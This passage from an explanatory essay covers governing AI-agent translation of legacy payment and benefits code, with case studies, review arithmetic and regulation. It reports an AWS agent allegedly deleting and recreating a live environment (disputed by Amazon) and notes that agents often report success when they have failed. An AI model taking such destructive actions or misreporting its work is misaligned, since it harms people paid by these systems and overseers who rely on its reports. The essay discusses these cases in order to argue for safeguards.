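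The second case is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), had caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. They said the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, and one said engineers had let it work without intervening.

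In *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, Amazon blames the interruption on a person who misconfigured a role (a set of access permissions). It says the incident affected only a cost-tracking tool in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. The Decoder reports that Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. But according to The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*, AWS then introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

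The two accounts are compatible. An engineer may have had overly broad permissions, and the agent may have used them to delete something. Amazon is right that a person or another tool could have done the same. On either account, the practical response is to limit the permissions, because the organization controls them and can't fully predict what the agent will do with them.

For a payment system, that suggests four limits:

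- **Separate credentials.** The agent gets its own account and never borrows an engineer's, so staff can see what it did and cancel its access without locking out a person.
- **No production writes.** The database itself refuses changes from that account. Lemkin's instruction was only text that the agent could fail to follow. The agent also can't delete backups or logs.
- **Reviewed releases.** The agent proposes a change, someone else reviews it, and separate software installs exactly the version that the reviewer approved. This includes data repairs and job scripts as well as program code.
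- **A person who can halt the change.** Someone on duty can hold the payment file or stop the switch without going through the agent or the new program.

These limits are hardest to keep after a bad cutover, when customers are waiting and an agent offers a repair in two minutes. The agent can still read logs from the live system, with personal data masked, and write the repair. A second person then needs perhaps 20 minutes to review it, compared with the three weeks Ulster Bank needed to recover.

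### Signs of silent errors

TSB's customers noticed its failure almost at once. A hidden change in behavior is much harder to notice, so staff have to know where to look and what the figures were before the switch.

| Sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| More complaints about one subject or from one group | A lost exception, such as code K |
| A changed denial rate for one kind of claim | A reversed condition or a wrong limit |
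| Balances that nobody can explain | Lost, repeated or mismatched transactions |
| More payments returned by banks | Damaged account numbers |
| More corrections by staff | An error that staff are working around |
| A rule that runs far more or less often | A misread field |

Complaints reveal errors better when they are grouped by subject than when they are only counted in total. Four days after TSB's switch, customers had made 10,315 complaints, about 800% above the forecast of 1,146, but complaints about each of the four most common subjects were more than 2,500% above forecast. A silent error may barely change the total. If the new benefits program ignored code K and 5% of the 1,200 people affected complained, the agency would get 60 extra complaints. Nobody would notice them among 9,000 a month, but they would be obvious if the agency grouped complaints by code.

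Refusal rates need the same breakdown. If an agency normally refuses 20% of 3,000 monthly claims, it should expect about 600 refusals. Chance will rarely move that number by more than 45, so a month with 700 needs an explanation. With only 40 claims from abroad, 12 refusals instead of the expected 8 could easily be chance, so staff should read those cases individually.

The agency can check every night that each account's opening balance, plus money in and minus money out, equals its closing balance. It should also watch its suspense accounts, which hold money the system can't match to a person. A suspense account that grows every night after the switch usually means the new program is failing to recognize some records.

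Counting how often each rule runs can expose an error before anyone loses money. If the count for code K falls from 1,200 to zero in the new program's first monthly run, the person on duty can hold the payment file before it goes to the bank. Staff still need to recalculate a sample of payments independently, because the amounts can be wrong even when the counts are normal.

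## Who must approve the change, and on what evidence

Someone has to approve the new program before it starts paying people, even though monitoring after the switch can limit the damage. That person should be responsible for the payments and shouldn't be the manager whose deadline depends on the approval. In a benefits agency, it could be the head of operations. The head of benefits policy would sign the register of intended changes, and an independent tester would report directly to both.

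### The approval file

The approver can't read a million lines of Java, so the decision rests on a file of evidence.

| Document | What it should contain | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every program, job script, control table and outside connection that changes, with exact versions | The team tested a different version |
| Register of intended changes | Each rule the team preserved, corrected or retired, and who decided | A correction has no owner |
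| Test results | Branch coverage, and the share of planted mistakes that the tests caught, by kind | The tests miss most rounding mistakes |
| Unexplained differences | Every difference without a known cause, with the people and money involved | One of them could leave someone unpaid |
| Parallel-run record | Cases compared, by kind, and the kinds that never came up | No January run and no replay of one |
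| Rollback rehearsal | How long it took, and which data came back correctly | Someone patched the software afterward |
| Authorship record | Which model and version wrote each program, and which person or model reviewed it | No person reviewed a high-harm program |
| Remedy plan | How the agency will find, tell and repay anyone it underpays | The agency will delete the old program or its inputs |

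Few organizations have previously needed an authorship record, which lists the model version that wrote each program. Suppose the team learns that one version misreads a rounding clause. If that version wrote 21 of the 100 programs, staff can recheck those 21 first. The record should include the raw test output and command logs, because agents often report success when they have failed.

Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects*, published in October 2026, gives six steps for defining a target, a certificate and a promotion policy. In ordinary usage, a target is what the new system has to achieve, a certificate is evidence that a piece of code achieves it, and a promotion policy is a rule for when that code may move closer to production. Deciding all three before the agents start is good advice, because nobody can then adjust the standard to fit the evidence.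 But a certificate for a piece of code can't show whether the staff can restore the old system on a Sunday night, or whether the agency can find the people it has underpaid, so the approver needs evidence of both in the file as well.

Anthropic, which sells the agents, says they can finish the code in months while change management "still sets the pace". Its *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* argues that companies designed their usual process, with its documents and sign-offs, when writing code was the slowest and most expensive stage. This is partly right, because sign-offs that existed only to ration programmers' time have lost their purpose. But sign-offs that protect people from a wrong payment matter more when code is cheaper to write, because there is more of it to check. Anthropic earns money from faster migrations, so it isn't the best judge of which sign-offs to keep.

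### How Queensland Health lowered its own standard

Queensland Health, which runs the Australian state's public hospitals, set sensible conditions for approving a new payroll system, then relaxed them until the system could go live (Chesterman, 2013, *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry*). The new system combined SAP for pay with Workbrain for rosters, to pay about 78,000 people under complicated employment agreements.

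The old system, LATTICE, lost its supplier's support in mid-2008. The state hired IBM in December 2007 to build shared systems for several departments, starting with the health payroll, which was due by July 31, 2008. By October 2008, IBM had met none of the contract's performance criteria. The state had paid it about A$32 million of the A$98 million price, and IBM now forecast a total of A$181 million. The state reduced the project to the health payroll alone.

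IBM and the state of Queensland had spent about a month defining what the payroll had to do, and they never agreed on a full list of requirements. They therefore argued throughout the project about whether a wrong payment was a defect, which IBM had to fix, or a new requirement, which the state had to pay for. Another Queensland hospital group, whose project succeeded, took three years to define its requirements.

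A steering committee relaxed the speed condition first. The contract required the main Monday pay process to finish a test within six hours, but it took more than ten. The committee decided the system had passed "half" of the gate and let the project continue.

The next stage was acceptance testing, in which testers run realistic cases to see whether the system is fit for use. The plan required the system to have no open defects of Severity 1 (showstoppers) or Severity 2 (major faults, including any wrong pay result) both to enter this stage and to leave it.

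| Date | What the managers did |
|---|---|
| May 2009 | Let the system into the third round with numerous Severity 2 defects, and agreed to disregard the severity ratings |
| July 2009 | Moved a number of Severity 2 defects to Severity 3, with no recorded reason beyond the parties' agreement |
| September 2009 | Let the system into the fourth round with 11 Severity 2 defects |
| December 2009 | Changed the contract so that Severity 2 defects needed only a management plan, and declared that the system had passed |
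| January 2010 | Let the system leave testing |

The four rounds produced 2,422 defect reports, of which roughly 1,800 were real and the rest were duplicates or false alarms. Brett Cowan, who managed the testing for an outside firm, finished the final report a few days after the board had passed the system. The tests had covered only 60% of the planned pay scenarios, and 26 serious defects were still open. Cowan told the state it could either delay and test the whole system properly or go live and accept an unknown number of further problems. An expert witness told the inquiry, "I haven't seen such an unequivocal sign of distress in a project."

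The managers replied in writing that delay was at least as risky, because LATTICE might fail. They had decided early on against a full parallel payroll test and never reconsidered. A report on March 1 listed other reasons to go ahead, including staff exhaustion. At 7 a.m. on Sunday, March 14, 2010, the project board approved the launch by telephone, with no objections.

The first payday went fairly well because that run contained no corrections to earlier pay periods. Corrections started with the second run, and overnight processing slowed. During the third, staff found that Workbrain sometimes displayed a success message for a timesheet it hadn't published, so those hours might never reach the pay system. Many employees received too little pay, too much or none. By late May, staff had logged about 2,800 problems, and about 1,000 were still open.

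The number of payroll staff rose from 650 to 1,010 by May 2012. Chesterman gives an estimated cost of about A$1.2 billion over eight years, but this probably includes the ordinary cost of running a payroll, which would overstate the damage. In August 2013 the Queensland Government (2013) still needed more than 800 workers to pay staff each fortnight and expected the extra costs to last until 2017.

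The fear about LATTICE was reasonable, because nobody would have been paid if it had failed. But the managers never seriously looked into extending its support, although one of them testified that it might have lasted another six months. A board member put the cost of delay at A$1 million a month. At that rate, a full year would have cost A$12 million, or 1% of the later estimate.

A written warning also failed to reach the health minister. In July 2009 a project director wrote the minister a memorandum describing the system's poor quality. One executive found it too long and emotive, and another chose to raise the concerns orally with the department's head. Both executives lost their jobs after the launch.

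An approver can guard against most of this with little effort. The file should show the original conditions next to the current ones, and record who made each change, when and why. If the team has reclassified a defect, the approver should see the old rating too. The approver should also receive the tester's unedited report before deciding, and ask the tester in person what the tests didn't cover.

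### Reading a million lines

If reviewers read 200 lines an hour, a million translated lines take

1,000,000 ÷ 200 = 5,000 hours

At 200 lines an hour, reviewing a million lines of code takes 5,000 hours. Few people can review code carefully for more than about four hours a day, so 20 reviewers would need 63 working days. At the same rate, 100 reviewers would need three years to review the 60 million lines at the US Social Security Administration, and they would all need to understand COBOL.

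Agents can write code much faster than people can review it. Anthropic reports that one of its engineers, Jarred Sumner, used Claude Code to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. The agents produced a million lines in less than two weeks. To review the code at that pace, Anthropic would have needed about 125 reviewers, each working four hours a day. The new version passed every existing test before the company adopted it, but 19 regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) were found afterward.

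Nineteen faults in a million lines is a very good result for a programming tool, whose users notice faults and report them. A benefits agency would worry more about the faults that nobody has reported. At one fault per 53,000 lines, a reviewer would read for about 263 hours to reach one, and would probably have stopped concentrating by then.

In a second project, Mike Krieger of Anthropic converted a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. The process had eight gates between phases, three rounds of adversarial review and a final comparison of every command's output with the original's. Reading the code would have taken 825 hours. Migration teams should copy the output comparison first, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

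Careful reviewers also miss many defects. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), Kemerer and Paulk found that programmers who read at 200 lines an hour or slower caught a little more than half of the defects in code. They were checking their own course exercises, so the figure is only a rough guide. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that models caught more bugs in AI-written code than paid human reviewers did. People who worked with a model caught about as many as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result, and the code was much shorter than a payroll system. Still, it would be optimistic to assume that a tired reviewer on the 800th page catches more than half of the defects.

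Reviewers can rank the code by the harm a mistake could do, instead of reading all of it. Suppose a million lines contain 100 evenly spread errors, and one line in ten decides who gets paid, how much or when. Suppose also that each reader independently catches half of the errors.

| Method | Hours | Serious errors missed | Other errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads everything | 5,000 | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 |
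| Two people each read the riskiest tenth | 1,000 | 2.5 of 10 | 90 of 90 |

The ranked review takes a fifth of the time and misses half as many serious errors. Two readers will miss some of the same errors, so the real gain is smaller. The readers miss all 90 of the other errors, so the team has to rely on tests and the parallel run to find them.

The ranking can be wrong, for instance if a small shared routine is scored lower than the payment program that uses it. Having people also read a random twentieth of the low-ranked code is worth the additional 225 hours. If they find a serious error there, the team should redo the ranking before anyone approves any changes.

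### What bank regulators require

No major regulator has a rule specifically for AI translation of legacy code. Existing rules cover changes to important systems, regardless of who or what wrote the changes.

In the UK, banks and payment firms have to identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the most disruption they could allow. Since March 2025 they have had to show that they can stay within those limits in severe but plausible circumstances. Regulators can also fine a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps, as they did after TSB's migration, which gives executives a strong reason to read the evidence before approving a change. But firms define tolerances mainly by time. A nightly program that underpays 1,200 people causes no outage, so it could stay within a tolerance of, say, 24 hours indefinitely. Firms may add other measures,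 and one that is migrating its payments should set a limit on wrong payments.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, comes closest to the approval file. Firms must record, test, assess, approve and verify every change to their systems, and the people who approve a change must be independent of those who request or build it. Firms also need a procedure for abandoning a failed change, and most must assess the risks of their legacy systems at least once a year. DORA sets no standard for how good the tests have to be, so a bank could submit tests that miss rounding mistakes as completely as those in the American Express study did.

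US bank supervision depends more on the judgment of examiners. They apply general standards of safety and soundness, a handbook on developing and maintaining software, and joint guidance from 2023 on managing outside suppliers, which would include an AI company. Banks don't usually need permission to replace a program. They must notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer incident has seriously disrupted their services, but a one-cent interest error on each account wouldn't qualify. If the bank is due for an examination, an examiner may find a weak testing process months after the switch.

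### Benefits systems and utilities

American states run many benefits programs with federal money, which comes with conditions. States need advance approval for large projects if they want the federal government to share the cost. For food benefits, the Department of Agriculture requires a pilot with real cases, usually lasting at least three months, before a new system goes statewide. For Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, the federal health department can require independent verification and validation, in which an outside organization checks the project's plans, progress and tests. The department can require this when a project misses a critical milestone, needs a complete redesign or looks likely to fail.

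The pilot rule is one of the best safeguards in any of these regimes because it requires live evidence. But a three-month pilot would miss January in most cases, and a pilot in one county may include nobody with code K. Independent verification also tends to start with projects that are visibly in trouble, and an AI translation that finishes early and under budget would not look like one. It might also cost too little to need federal approval in advance, since the thresholds depend on spending. These conditions apply to states, not to the Social Security Administration's own systems.

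In North America, a mandatory standard called CIP-010 covers changes to the computers that matter most to the high-voltage power grid. Utilities must keep a record of the software on each system, authorize every change to it, and check afterward that their security controls still work. For the most critical systems, they must also test changes before installing them. These requirements are about security, so a translated control program that opens a valve too far could pass every check because the passwords and network settings haven't changed. The standard doesn't cover customer billing.

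CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, covers AI in the systems that run physical equipment such as dams, pumps and power lines. It asks owners to understand the risks of AI, decide whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. It also warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. The same risk applies to programmers who no longer read the old code.

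The guidance is voluntary, and it covers AI that operates inside these environments. CISA expects language models to be used mostly in office networks, perhaps on data exported from the plant. A translation agent fits that description because it writes the new meter program on an office network. The meter then runs ordinary code with no AI in it, so an owner could follow the guidance faithfully and never check whether the new program takes 96 readings a day or 90.

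### Does the EU AI Act apply?

An AI agent that only writes the code probably doesn't count as a "high-risk" system, the category on which the EU AI Act places its heaviest duties. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list also includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits.

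The translated program isn't an AI system under the Act, because it follows fixed rules and doesn't infer anything from its inputs. The agent is an AI system, but its job is to write code, not to control the pumps or decide the claims. The Act's wording doesn't easily support a broader reading, though a regulator could argue that an agent's mistakes endanger the supply as much as a faulty controller would.

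The answer changes if the agent stays in use after the translation is finished. An agent that adjusts a grid's control software while it is running could well be a safety component, and an agent that settles claims the translated program can't handle would be deciding eligibility. An organization that keeps its translation agent for maintenance should therefore check again which rules apply.

Even then, it has time, because amendments now in force moved the start of the Annex III duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* attributes the delay partly to the fact that the technical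 standards companies needed weren't ready. The amendments didn't change the Act's basic structure, so they don't extend it to translation agents either.

The companies that make general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, such as documenting their models for customers. That documentation may help a bank choose a model, but it can't show whether the model translated a pension rule correctly.

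### Should regulators approve each translation?

Some systems, such as the Social Security Administration's, might justify requiring a regulator to approve the specific change, because people can't switch to another provider the way they can leave a bank that makes mistakes. The Queensland project shows how easily an exhausted board can talk itself into a launch, and an outside regulator wouldn't share that exhaustion. A regulator could also compare institutions. If 30 banks use the same model and it misreads the same clause at all of them, the regulator would see a pattern where each bank sees only one odd difference.

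There are also arguments against a special rule for AI. The danger comes from changes in the system's behavior, which human programmers can also cause, and a rule only for AI would not have covered Queensland, Phoenix or TSB. Regulators would struggle to hire enough people who understand both COBOL and AI, so they could end up checking only that the paperwork exists. Long waits for approval would also encourage organizations to bundle their changes into one big launch, which is the riskiest way to switch.

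Delay has its own risk, which depends on the condition of the old system. Suppose the invented benefits system has a 1% chance each month of missing payday for everyone. A three-month review then adds about 27,000 late payments on average (3% of 900,000). Suppose also that the review has a one-in-five chance of catching an error that would underpay or overpay 8,400 people every month for a year, for a total of 100,800 wrong payments. On average, the review prevents about 20,000 wrong payments. The two numbers are close, but most people would rather be paid two days late once than lose $300 every month. If the old system's monthly risk is only 0.1%, the review adds just 2,700 late payments and is clearly worth the wait.

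An approver needs evidence about both the new system and the old one, including the old system's record of failures, its spare parts and the price of extended support.

On balance, existing change rules are sound for most systems, provided regulators ask for better evidence. For the few systems where a hidden error could harm many people, an extra requirement, lighter than mandatory approval, seems justified. The organization would send the approval file to its regulator or auditor 60 days before the switch, and the regulator could object but wouldn't have to approve. A central agency such as Social Security, which has no such outside supervisor, could send the file to its inspector general. The requirement should apply whether people or agents wrote the code.

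### Notice, appeal and back-payment

Some errors will get through any approval, so the agency should decide before the switch how it will correct them. It must also be able to work out who lost what by rerunning the affected months through the old program. If it has deleted that program or its inputs, it will have to ask people to come forward, and most of the 1,200 people with code K won't know they have a claim.

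A useful notice shows the calculation so that the recipient can check it. If the letter shows "$1,200, minus $300 for your other pension" instead of just "your payment is $900", someone with code K can see that the agency has applied a reduction it promised never to make. The agency should send these letters with the first payment from the new system and tell people how to reach someone who can correct a mistake.

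The right to appeal is well established in American law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments. The Social Security Administration generally gives people 60 days to appeal a decision. But people may not discover a hidden error until long afterward, as happened in Michigan, so the appeal period for an error caused by a migration should start when the agency tells the person about it. The official who hears the appeal should work from the law and the person's records, because running the new program again would only repeat the error.

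Back-payment rules can also leave people short. States generally restore no more than 12 months of lost federal food benefits, counted back from when the agency learned of the loss. If the same limit applied to the 1,200 people with code K and the error lasted 18 months, each would lose $5,400 and get back $3,600. Together they would be $2.16 million short. An agency that can't change such a limit itself should ask the legislature for an exception before the switch.

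Bank customers have somewhat better protection. Under US rules on electronic transfers, a customer generally has 60 days after receiving a statement to report an error. The bank then has ten business days to investigate, or usually up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the money. But this procedure starts when a customer complains, so a bank that finds a translation error itself should repay everyone affected without waiting for complaints.

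The remedy plan should also include a rule for overpayments. Someone who received $50 a month too much for a year may have spent all $600 in good faith. The Social Security Administration can waive repayment when the person wasn't at fault and paying it back would cause hardship or be unfair. After a migration error, the agency already knows that its own program caused the overpayment, so it could waive small amounts automatically and use its staff's time to help the people it underpaid. Those people may also have paid late fees or borrowed to cover the rent, and the plan should specify who will refund those costs and from which budget.
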